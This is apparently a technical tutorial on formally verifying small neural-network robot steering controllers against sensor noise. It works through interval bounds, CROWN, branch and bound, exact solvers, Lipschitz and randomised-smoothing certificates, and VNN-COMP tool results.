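A controller with constant scores of 1 for FORWARD and 0 for LEFT and RIGHT never changes its action. Its radius is therefore infinite at every scan, but it will drive into any wall ahead of it. Local robustness only compares the controller's actions with the one it picked at the nominal scan, so it cannot show whether that action was correct. Leino and Fredrikson use a stricter measure, verified-robust accuracy, which counts an input only if the network is both correct and robust there. This works for the wall follower, whose rule supplies the correct command. It is harder to apply to the TurtleBot3 controller, which learned by trial and error and often has several reasonable actions.

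Local robustness can also be too strict, because it forbids harmless switches between LEFT and RIGHT. Suppose the TurtleBot3 faces a box with free space on both sides, and the scores are 1.00 for LEFT, 0.99 for RIGHT and 0.20 for FORWARD. Certification could fail at almost any ε, even if the controller never chooses FORWARD, which is the only requirement that matters here.

The weaker guarantee uses a set S of allowed actions and requires F(x′) to be in S for every x′ in the perturbation set. In terms of scores, the best allowed action must beat the best forbidden one:

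max z_a(x′) over a in S > max z_b(x′) over b not in S

In the example, the relevant lead is now 0.80 instead of 0.01. Marzari and colleagues write the condition for their lidar-guided robot in this form, as max(LEFT, RIGHT) > FORWARD. The table compares this condition with the requirement that a LEFT command stay LEFT, using L, R and F for the three scores.

| Requirement | Condition on every scan in the set | Counterexample |
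|---|---|---|
| The action stays LEFT | L > F and L > R | A scan with F ≥ L or R ≥ L |
| The action is never FORWARD | L > F or R > F | A scan with F ≥ L and F ≥ R |

The "or" in the second row applies to each scan separately, so LEFT may beat FORWARD on some scans and RIGHT may beat it on the others. An engineer who tries to prove that LEFT alone or RIGHT alone beats FORWARD on every scan in the set may therefore fail for both, even though the controller is safe.

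The boundary argument does not rule out this guarantee, because the allowed sets for different situations can overlap. Suppose FORWARD is forbidden when the front distance is below 20 cm and every action is allowed otherwise. A controller that switches from FORWARD to a turn at 50 cm can then tolerate errors of almost 30 cm wherever the restriction applies. The ordinary radius is still zero at 50 cm, but both actions are allowed there.

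Leino and Fredrikson propose a related definition, affinity robustness, in which the designer lists groups of labels that may be confused with one another. For some k, the set of the top k labels must stay the same throughout the ball and lie within one group. This is stricter than requiring that the controller never choose FORWARD. If one scan ranks the actions LEFT, FORWARD, RIGHT and another ranks them RIGHT, FORWARD, LEFT, the controller chooses FORWARD on neither, but the top action and the set of the top two both differ between the scans.

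They tested the definition on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five advisories that run from hard left through straight ahead to hard right. They grouped each advisory with its neighbours, in pairs, so an error could shift the advice by one step. At an L2 radius of 0.01 in the network's input units, the network was correct and certified on 74.9% of a synthetic dataset, and it could not certify 19.5%. Its inputs describe the two aircraft rather than range readings. Pairing neighbours would be a mistake for a robot facing a box, because it would permit a change from LEFT to FORWARD. The safe pair there is LEFT and RIGHT, which are at opposite ends of the list.

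Repeatedly switching between two turns can cause a failure over many steps, even when each turn is safe on its own. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle with five steering commands to pass an obstacle on either side. The vehicle took its position as input, not range readings, and always moved forward while steering. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, it passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line. When it started on the line, the noise made it alternate between left and right until it hit the obstacle. The TurtleBot3 turns on the spot, so the same alternation would probably make it swing back and forth without moving forward.

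### One scan, a region, a probability or a whole drive

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one decision or many, and how strong it is. Four kinds of guarantee matter for a steering controller.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One scan | No scan in the perturbation set around x gives a forbidden action | Every other situation the robot meets |
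| Region | No scan in a stated region of sensor space gives a forbidden action | Scans outside the region |
| Probability | Under stated noise, a forbidden action has a probability of at most δ | The remaining δ, and noise of any other kind |
| Whole drive | No run from the stated starting positions ends in a collision | Whatever the model of the robot and its surroundings omits |

The first two guarantees differ only in the set of scans they cover. A region might contain every scan with a front reading below 20 cm, whatever the other readings are. This covers far more than a box around one scan, but it includes scans that no real room would produce, and the controller has to meet the guarantee on those too. The region is defined by reported distances, so if the sensor may be off by up to 2 cm, the region has to extend to 22 cm to rule out FORWARD whenever the true distance is below 20 cm.

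A probabilistic guarantee can hold even when a few very unlikely scans rule out a formal one. However, the engineer has to justify the noise distribution. A small failure probability δ for one decision also does not by itself give the risk over a whole drive, because consecutive scans of the same scene can share the same error.

For a whole drive, the requirement concerns the robot's positions over time. Marzari and colleagues write it as s_t ∉ S_unsafe for every time t ≥ 0 and every starting state s₀ in a given set, where S_unsafe contains the collision states. Proving this requires a model of how the robot moves and what its sensor would return at each position. A result about single decisions can supply part of the proof. For example, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes how to find every action the network could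 choose in a small region of states and then follow all of them forward.

Avoiding collisions is not enough, since a robot that never moves also satisfies that requirement. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain how temporal logic expresses both halves of the task:

□ ¬collision ∧ ◇ target

A temporal logic formula can require that the robot never collides and eventually reaches the target. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and numerical thresholds. It also uses the word "robustness" differently, to mean the margin by which a run meets the requirement. If a run had to stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle and came no closer than 12 cm, its robustness is 2 cm, regardless of sensor noise.

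### Reading a verifier's answer

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) uses the standard labels for a verifier's answer. SAT means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while UNSAT means that the property holds. SAT can be misread as meaning that the property is satisfied.

Many tools compute an output set R that contains every combination of scores the scans in the perturbation set can produce, rather than searching directly for a counterexample. R usually contains extra combinations that none of these scans produce, because an exact set would take too long to calculate. Let U be the set of unsafe scores. If R and U do not overlap, the controller is safe on the whole perturbation set. If R lies entirely inside U, every scan in the perturbation set leads to a forbidden action. If R lies only partly inside U,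 the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of scores that never occur.

For the robot facing a box, a verifier can bound FORWARD's score minus the higher of the other two scores, where a difference of zero or more is unsafe. Lower and upper bounds of −0.8 and −0.1 prove safety, bounds of 0.2 and 0.9 prove a violation, and bounds of −0.3 and 0.4 prove neither.

For tools of this kind, Marzari and colleagues instead say that the controller violates the property if and only if R lies inside the unsafe set. That condition is sufficient for a violation but not necessary. Under this definition, the bounds of −0.3 and 0.4 are not a violation, although some scan may well make FORWARD win. The definition would fail even if R were exact, because a single bad scan is a violation even when the rest of R lies outside the unsafe set. Their definition for tools that search for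 counterexamples is correct, and *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) gives only a sufficient condition for safety. The same one-way reasoning applies to whole drives. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), the real system is safe if an overestimate of the states it can reach contains no unsafe state.

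The survey also uses the same symbol for the unsafe scores in its definitions and the safe condition in its lidar example. If an engineer copied the example's formula into a tool that expects the unsafe set, the tool would search for an input that makes the robot turn away from the box, so a SAT result would indicate safe behavior on that input instead of a violation.

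## Computing a certified bound for one scan

Whether a verifier's bounds settle a query depends on how closely they follow the network's arithmetic. A network with two readings and two hidden units is small enough to compare the main methods by hand. Let f be the front range and l the left range, both in metres:

h₁ = ReLU(f + l − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(f − l)
FORWARD = h₁ + h₂
TURN = 0.6

At f = 1.0 and l = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.5, so FORWARD scores 1.0 and wins by 0.4. Certifying this scan for a given ε requires proving that FORWARD's score stays above 0.6 for all shifts of up to ε in each reading.

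### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer lie within r of a centre c, where r lists a separate half-width for each input, the weighted sums satisfy

new centre = Wc + b
new half-width = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU step then replaces any negative end of an interval by zero.

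In the example, f + l − 1 and f − l both lie between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε. Neither can become negative while ε is below 0.25, so

FORWARD ≥ (0.5 − 2ε) + (0.5 − 2ε) = 1 − 4ε

This is above 0.6 for every ε below 0.10, which gives a certified radius of 10 cm. The bound is pessimistic because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which occurs when the left reading is too short, with the lowest value of h₂, which occurs when the left reading is too long. No scan has both errors at once, but the intervals don't record that the two units share a reading.

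With the left wall at 0.9 m, the sums become 0.9 and 0.1, and FORWARD again scores 1.0. Once ε reaches 0.05, h₂ can drop to zero but no further, so from there on FORWARD ≥ 0.9 − 2ε. Intervals therefore certify every ε below 0.15. The margin is the same as before, but the ReLU has removed part of the loss that intervals count even though it cannot occur.

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. When several actions have learned scores, it helps to subtract the competing action's last-layer weights from those of the highest-scoring action before computing the bound. The method then bounds the difference between the two scores directly, which is never worse than bounding each score separately.

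### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the best-known method of this type, bounds the score difference by a linear function of the readings. Each reading stays in the formula as a variable, so opposite effects can cancel. At f = 1.0 and l = 0.5, both sums stay positive for ε below 0.25, and the ReLU step changes nothing:

FORWARD = (f + l − 1) + (f − l) = 2f − 1 ≥ 1 − 2ε

The left reading no longer appears, and the bound certifies every ε below 0.20. This is the true radius, because a front reading of 0.8 m gives FORWARD a score of exactly 0.6, which is a tie.

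A unit is unstable if its weighted sum a can be either negative or positive within the box. If a lies between L < 0 and U > 0, CROWN encloses the unit between two straight lines:

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ U(a − L) / (U − L), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope α from 0 to 1. To find a lower bound on a score difference, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It substitutes the lower line for each unstable unit with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each one with a negative coefficient. The result is a linear function with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, and its lowest value over the box is

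value at the nominal scan − ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)

If each reading has its own limit εᵢ, the subtracted term is the sum of εᵢ|cᵢ|. In a deeper network, CROWN needs L and U for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward calculation for each layer.

The scan with l = 0.9 shows why the slope matters. Here h₂ is unstable once ε exceeds 0.05.

- With slope 0, FORWARD ≥ f + l − 1 ≥ 0.9 − 2ε, which certifies every ε below 0.15.
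- With slope 1, FORWARD ≥ (f + l − 1) + (f − l) = 2f − 1 ≥ 1 − 2ε, which certifies every ε below 0.20.

For slopes α between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.15 + 0.05α metres. The true radius is 20 cm, since f = 0.8 and l = 0.8 produce a tie, so slope 0 underestimates it by a quarter. A common rule chooses slope 1 if U is larger than −L and slope 0 otherwise, which gives the better limit here. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid, though looser, if the adjustment stops early.

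### A scan that needs splitting

At f = 0.5 and l = 0.5, both sums are zero and TURN wins by 0.6 to 0. The proof now needs an upper bound on FORWARD. Each sum lies between −2ε and 2ε, so intervals give FORWARD ≤ 4ε and certify every ε below 0.15. The upper line for each unit is (a + 2ε)/2, and adding the two lines gives

FORWARD ≤ (f + l − 1 + 2ε)/2 + (f − l + 2ε)/2 = f − 0.5 + 2ε ≤ 3ε

This bound certifies every ε below 0.20, but the true radius is 0.30. Adjusting the slopes of the lower lines can't help, because the bound uses only the upper lines.

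Branch and bound divides the problem into cases in which fewer units are unstable, then bounds each case separately. Three cases are enough here:

| Case | Formula for FORWARD | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| f < l | h₁, since h₂ = 0 | 2ε |
| f ≥ l and f + l < 1 | f − l, since h₁ = 0 | 2ε |
| f ≥ l and f + l ≥ 1 | 2f − 1 | 2ε |

All three bounds stay below 0.6 while ε is below 0.30, and a front reading of 0.8 m again gives a tie. Comparing f with l alone would not have been enough, because where f ≥ l, h₁ is still unstable and the linear bound is still 3ε.

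In general, the program bounds the whole box first. If the bound is inconclusive, it picks an unstable unit, creates one case where the unit's sum is negative and one where it isn't, and repeats the process on both. It stops when it has proved every case or found a scan that changes the action. A network has finitely many units, and once all of them have a fixed sign, each score is linear. Branch and bound is therefore complete if it solves these linear cases exactly.

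Older versions solved a linear program for every case. *Beta-CROWN* instead builds the conditions that define a case into the bound calculation, and reports speedups of up to a thousand times. The tool α,β-CROWN combines this method with α-CROWN's adjustable slopes. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added a step that uses linear constraints to remove parts of a case that need no further work. Kaulen and colleagues report that this step can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when verifying the stability of a learned controller.

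A program can split the box of readings instead of the ReLU units. Cutting the example's box in half at l = 0.5 improves the linear bound from 3ε to 8ε/3 in each half, which raises the certified radius from 20 cm to 22.5 cm. Further cuts bring the radius closer to 30 cm. The verifier PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLU units of larger ones.

Another option is a tighter relaxation that needs less splitting. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, reports bounds that often match the exact answer and are consistently tighter than those of standard semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that takes more computation than linear programming. The tighter bounds have to justify the extra computation, though, since *Beta-CROWN* certified more inputs than semidefinite methods in about a thousandth of the time.

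### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer program describes the network without approximation. For each unstable unit it adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h ≤ Uδ
h ≤ a − L(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces h = a, and δ = 0 forces h = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so an optimisation program can find the highest value of FORWARD − TURN over the box.

At f = l = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the highest possible FORWARD is 0.5, which proves that TURN wins throughout. If δ could be a fraction, the maximum would be 0.75, the same as the linear bound 3ε. Mixed-integer solvers usually start from this fractional problem and then fix one δ after another, so they too use branch and bound. Tight values of L and U reduce the number of branches, so α,β-CROWN computes them with linear relaxation before it passes a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

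The solver can also treat ε as an unknown and find the smallest value for which FORWARD's score reaches TURN's. That value is the true radius, so no separate search over ε is needed.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values for the readings and units that satisfies the box, the weighted sums, every ReLU equation and the condition FORWARD ≥ TURN. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that extends the earlier tool Reluplex, first solves the linear conditions without the ReLU equations. In the example it might obtain f = l = 0.5 with h₁ = h₂ = 0.3, which satisfies FORWARD ≥ TURN. But both sums are zero at this scan, so h₁ and h₂ should be zero too. The solver tries to repair such a mismatch, and if repairs keep failing, it splits the unit into its two cases. If the linear conditions have no solution in any of the cases, the box contains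 no counterexample.

NeuralSAT, another solver of this type, also learns from failed branches. For example, if it finds that two units cannot both be positive, it records the conflict and skips every later branch that contains that combination.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space. If an error of size ε can change the lead over a rival by at most Kε, then the action cannot change as long as

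m(x) > Kε

where m(x) is the margin over that rival. The usual way to find a valid K is to multiply together a bound for each layer. In the example, errors of ε in the readings change each weighted sum by at most 2ε, and FORWARD adds two units, so K = 4. The certified radius is 0.4/4 = 10 cm at both FORWARD scans and 0.6/4 = 15 cm at the TURN scan.

The smallest valid K for this network is 2, which would give the true radius at all three scans, so the shortfall in the certified radius comes entirely from multiplying the layers' bounds. In larger networks, even the smallest K can underestimate the radius, because it depends on the steepest part of the network, however far that part is from the scan.

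| Method | f = 1.0, l = 0.5 | f = 1.0, l = 0.9 | f = 0.5, l = 0.5 | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 10 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation | 20 cm | 15 to 20 cm | 20 cm | Yes | No |
| Lipschitz, by layers | 10 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | Yes | No |
| Mixed-integer, SMT, or branch and bound | 20 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | Yes | Yes |

The soundness column assumes exact arithmetic and a program without bugs.

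Most certifiers of this kind use the L2 ball instead of a box. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* multiplies together the L2 norms of all layers except the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two actions' last-layer weights. In the example, both factors are √2, so K = 2 and the L2 radius at the first scan is 20 cm, which guarantees a box of 20/√2, or about 14 cm. With 24 readings, the same L2 radius would guarantee a box of only about 4 cm.

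The advantage is speed, because the engineer computes K once and each scan then needs only a forward pass and a few comparisons. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured average times of 0.78 to 1.38 milliseconds per input for networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers. A robot that receives nine scans a second has about 110 milliseconds for each, enough to run the check while driving.

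K must not be an underestimate. Power iteration, a popular algorithm for estimating a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early can lead to a false certificate. Gram iteration approaches the value from above, so it is safe to stop at any point.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

Apart from the Lipschitz check and the mixed-integer version that minimises ε, these methods handle one fixed ε at a time. A binary search over ε then finds a certified radius. This works because the box for a smaller ε lies inside the box for a larger one, so a proof for 5 cm also covers 4 cm.

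The search needs a lower and an upper limit on the true radius. The lower limit is the largest ε for which there is a proof. If an attack, such as the gradient search described earlier, finds a scan that changes the action, the upper limit is the largest difference in any single reading between that scan and the nominal one. The engineer can often lower this limit by testing points on the straight line between the two scans.

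Suppose an attack on the TURN scan finds f = 0.82 and l = 0.5, where FORWARD scores 0.64. The true radius is then at most 32 cm. A search with linear bounds would run as follows:

| ε tested | Bound on FORWARD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.48 | Proved |
| 0.24 | 0.72 | Not proved |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | Not proved |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | Proved |
| 0.19 | 0.57 | Proved |

The certified radius is 19 cm so far, and the true radius is between 19 and 32 cm. The failure at 24 cm doesn't lower the upper limit, because it shows only that this method found no proof. With branch and bound, the tests at 24 and 29 cm succeed and a test at 30 cm returns the tie at f = 0.80, so the true radius is between 29 and 30 cm.

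Ten tests narrow an interval of one metre to about a millimetre. For a controller with three actions, each test has to rule out the two actions not chosen, so 100 scans can require 2,000 comparisons. If the engineer only wants to know whether the controller tolerates the sensor's 2 cm error, one test per scan at ε = 2 cm is enough.

A program can occasionally verify a larger box after failing on a smaller one, because it chose different slopes or splits, or ran out of time on the smaller one. Each proof is still valid, so the engineer can use the largest ε for which a proof succeeded.

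### How the cost grows

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that was always fast could also solve many famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Suppose the inputs p, q and s lie between 0 and 1, and the formula contains the clause "p or q or s". The unit

ReLU(1 − p − q − s)

is zero if at least one input is 1, and it equals one if all three are 0. Another expression, p − ReLU(2p − 1), is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1, so it can exclude values in between. With enough such units, asking whether the network can produce a certain output is the same as asking whether the formula can be true.

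This result concerns the worst case. The TurtleBot3 controller described earlier has 32 ReLU units, each either positive or zero, which gives 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Its predecessor, with 128 units, has 2¹²⁸. Within the box around a single scan, however, most units keep the same sign. If six are unstable, there are at most 64 combinations to check. Each further unstable unit can double the number, and a larger ε makes more units unstable.

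The hardest queries are usually those with ε close to the true radius. A simple bound often certifies a much smaller ε immediately, and an attack quickly finds a counterexample for a much larger one.

The number of readings limits how many combinations of active and inactive units can occur. A single hidden layer of 16 units has 65,536 combinations, but at most 137 can occur with two readings and at most 26,333 with seven. With 16 or more readings, all 65,536 can occur. More readings also make splitting the box less practical. Halving every reading's interval once produces 128 boxes for 7 readings and almost 17 million for 24.

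Extra readings can shrink the radius even when the proof is exact. If a 1 cm error in any reading lowers the margin by 0.01, then 1 cm errors in 7 readings can together lower it by 0.07, and in 24 readings by 0.24. The computation needed for interval propagation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

### How the tools compare

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions. In each query, the verifier checked whether noise in the inputs could change a single decision. The tasks were ACAS Xu (the aircraft collision-avoidance system mentioned earlier), Dubin's rejoin (flying in formation with another aircraft), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft).

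Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well across the benchmarks.

None of these tasks uses a range scan. Each has at most about eight inputs, mainly positions, speeds and angles. The comparison suggests starting with a tool like α,β-CROWN for a steering network, but the tools may rank differently on 24 correlated distance readings. Exact solvers may also do well on a controller with only 32 hidden units, because faster bounds save less work on a small network.

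The survey lists nnenum and PyRAT as sound but not complete, whereas their developers describe both tools as complete for ReLU networks in descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests tools on a much wider range of networks. In 2025, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. Seven tools completed the main track of 16 benchmarks. Several use zonotopes or star sets, shapes that enclose possible values more tightly than a box because they record how the values depend on each other.

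| Tool | Main method | Score | Queries solved | Wrong or unsupported answers | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 2025 competition release |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with learned conflicts | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 8c6a493 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 4a9a4f0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and units | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 6f19230 |
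| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 696e20d |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 8346c68 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 0ec47e5 |

The codes in the last column identify the exact version of each program's source code. Marabou did not take part in VNN-COMP 2025. α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Engineers can also run it from MATLAB since release R2026a, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows.

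ACAS Xu is the benchmark closest to a steering controller, because its networks also choose from a short list of turns. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. When researchers first verified these networks, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. A controller with 32 units should usually be much easier to verify, although it has more inputs, which makes splitting the box less effective.

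*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes more than a dozen queries on small vision transformers for which only one tool has a recorded run time, about one second per query. No second tool confirms those proofs, and a transformer has little in common with a small steering network.

### False certificates from bugs

A sound method can still produce false certificates if its program contains an error. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reports three such errors in the Lipschitz certifier that Leino and colleagues published, including the mishandled tie described earlier and one that affected networks with very small weights.

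To demonstrate it, the researchers trained an ordinary network to recognise handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the network's sensitivity stayed essentially the same, but the program began to calculate a Lipschitz bound that was far too small. At an L2 radius of 1.58, it certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust. The researchers then found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the certified images. Rounding inside the certifier caused the remaining problem, a Lipschitz bound of zero for networks with tiny weights.

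The replacement certifier calculates with exact fractions and is written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools can check a proof that the code meets its specification. This removes the errors in the certifier, but the proof still assumes that the neural network calculates exactly.

When tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. To catch such cases, one benchmark turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas into ReLU networks, so the right answers are known in advance. SobolBox's 55 wrong or unsupported answers are less surprising than those of other tools, because its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound.

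### False certificates from rounding

The rounding mentioned earlier occurs because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. At 16-bit precision, distances between 2 and 4 m are stored in steps of about 2 mm, so the reading loses accuracy before the network processes it. At 32-bit precision, the steps are thousands of times smaller, but the rounding errors from many operations can still add up.

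Murray tested whether the Dafny certifier's bounds are conservative enough to cover these errors. He used an attack to find an image close to an ordinary one but classified differently. He then searched along the line between the two images for a pair on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and moved the certified image as far away as he could while its certificate still covered the other one. This search found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tested. Their radii were too small to matter in practice at 32-bit precision, but some were large enough to matter at 16-bit precision.

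He then calculated how much extra margin rounding requires, and his program certifies an input only if

m(x) − Kε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

Here E_centre bounds the effect of rounding on the nominal input, and E_ball bounds its effect on every other input in the ball. The stricter check rejected all the false certificates he had constructed, at least 30 for each combination of network and precision he tested. The table shows the downside of this check on ordinary test images at 32-bit precision.

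| Images | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Average increase in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to its 3,072 inputs, which let more error accumulate. A steering network that takes 7 or 24 readings should therefore lose much less. But at 16-bit precision the check certified none of the ordinary test images, so it may not help an engineer who compresses a controller to fit a small processor.

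For checks before deployment, Murray also runs the network at 64-bit precision to measure the actual rounding error at the nominal input, and uses this in place of the worst-case estimate E_centre. With this change, 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 35.95% under exact arithmetic.

The problem affects complete verifiers as well as Lipschitz bounds. Jia and Rinard had earlier found that complete verifiers can issue false certificates at radii large enough to matter. These verifiers are particularly vulnerable because they certify right up to the decision boundary. Few verifiers account for rounding in the network. PyRAT protects its own calculations against rounding errors, but its guarantee applies only to a network that uses exact arithmetic. ERAN, an older verifier based on linear relaxation, accounts for the network's rounding, but takes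 tens of seconds per image on networks that Murray's program checks in about a millisecond.

Rounding can also make a counterexample disappear. The VNN-COMP organisers first noticed in 2025 that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They published a second ranking that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. In that ranking, NNV and nnenum swapped places, and SobolBox's count of correctly proved properties fell from 1,122 to 740. A counterexample this close to the boundary may disappear on the robot's own processor, so an engineer should replay it there before trying to fix the controller.

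## Certificates that rest on probability

Deterministic bounds require access to the controller's weights and take a lot of computation for large networks. An alternative is to run the controller on many randomly altered scans and derive a guarantee from how often it chooses each action.

### A vote over noisy scans

Randomised smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, runs the controller on the noisy scan, and repeats this many times. The robot then carries out the action that came up most often. Let p be the probability that the controller picks this action on one noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for p above one half the majority action stays the same for every scan within an L2 distance of

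R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1 m and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.233 m.

The theorem holds because a sensor error moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds still overlap. If the error has L2 length d, the worst possible controller has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the error, and the majority action's probability falls to

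Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.91 after an error of 10 cm, to 0.63 after 20 cm and to 0.5 after 23.3 cm, where another action could be equally likely. A real controller might have exactly such a boundary, so p alone is not enough to certify a larger ball.

The proof assumes nothing about the controller. The controller can have any number of layers, cap its readings at 1 m or keep only the smallest reading in each arc, provided the noise is added before these steps.

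When several actions share the vote, a more precise formula uses the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the top two actions:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Suppose a TurtleBot3 faces a box, and 50% of the noisy copies give LEFT, 49% RIGHT and 1% FORWARD. At σ = 0.1 m, LEFT's radius is about 1 mm. FORWARD needs at least a third of the copies to win a three-way vote, and an error of length d raises its share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + d/σ). Its share therefore stays below a third up to d = 18.9 cm, so the guarantee that the robot never drives into the box holds for much larger errors than the guarantee that it turns left.

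### The square-root penalty

As with the Lipschitz bounds, an L2 radius of R over n readings guarantees only a box in which each reading can change by up to ε = R/√n. For a radius of 0.233 m, ε is 8.8 cm with 7 readings and 4.7 cm with 24. A scanner that measures every half degree across 270° returns 541 readings, which reduces ε to 1.0 cm.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, because the program can only estimate p. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning action and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on its probability. Reusing the first batch would tend to overestimate p. If all n copies in the second batch give the guessed action, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The table shows this best case for σ = 0.1 m.

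| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | L2 radius | Box for 24 readings | Box for 541 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 15.0 cm | 3.1 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 24.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 32.0 cm | 6.5 cm | 1.4 cm |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 38.1 cm | 7.8 cm | 1.6 cm |

Using a thousand times as many copies multiplies the radius by only about 2.5. To certify p = 0.99, 688 copies are enough if they all agree, as are 10,000 copies if about 70 disagree.

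Raising σ is the other way to enlarge the radius. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise than small ones, which offsets the square-root penalty. The same may hold for a dense lidar scan, in which many neighbouring beams hit the same wall, if the controller has learned to average them.

### The costs of voting

The certificate covers the majority vote, not the original network, and the two can behave differently. Suppose a controller turns sharply right whenever the smallest of its four front readings is below 0.9 m, and otherwise drives forward. If the wall is equally far away on all four beams and σ is 0.1 m, the smallest noisy reading is typically about 10 cm too short, so the vote switches to the right turn at 1.0 m. With 121 beams in the same arc, it switches at 1.15 m.

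Large noise can also make the controller perform poorly, so Cohen and colleagues train the network on inputs with the same noise. This helps, but accuracy still falls as the noise grows. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of undisturbed images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A steering network needs far less computation. The TurtleBot3 controller uses 448 multiplications per scan, so running it on 100,000 noisy copies of a scan takes about 45 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

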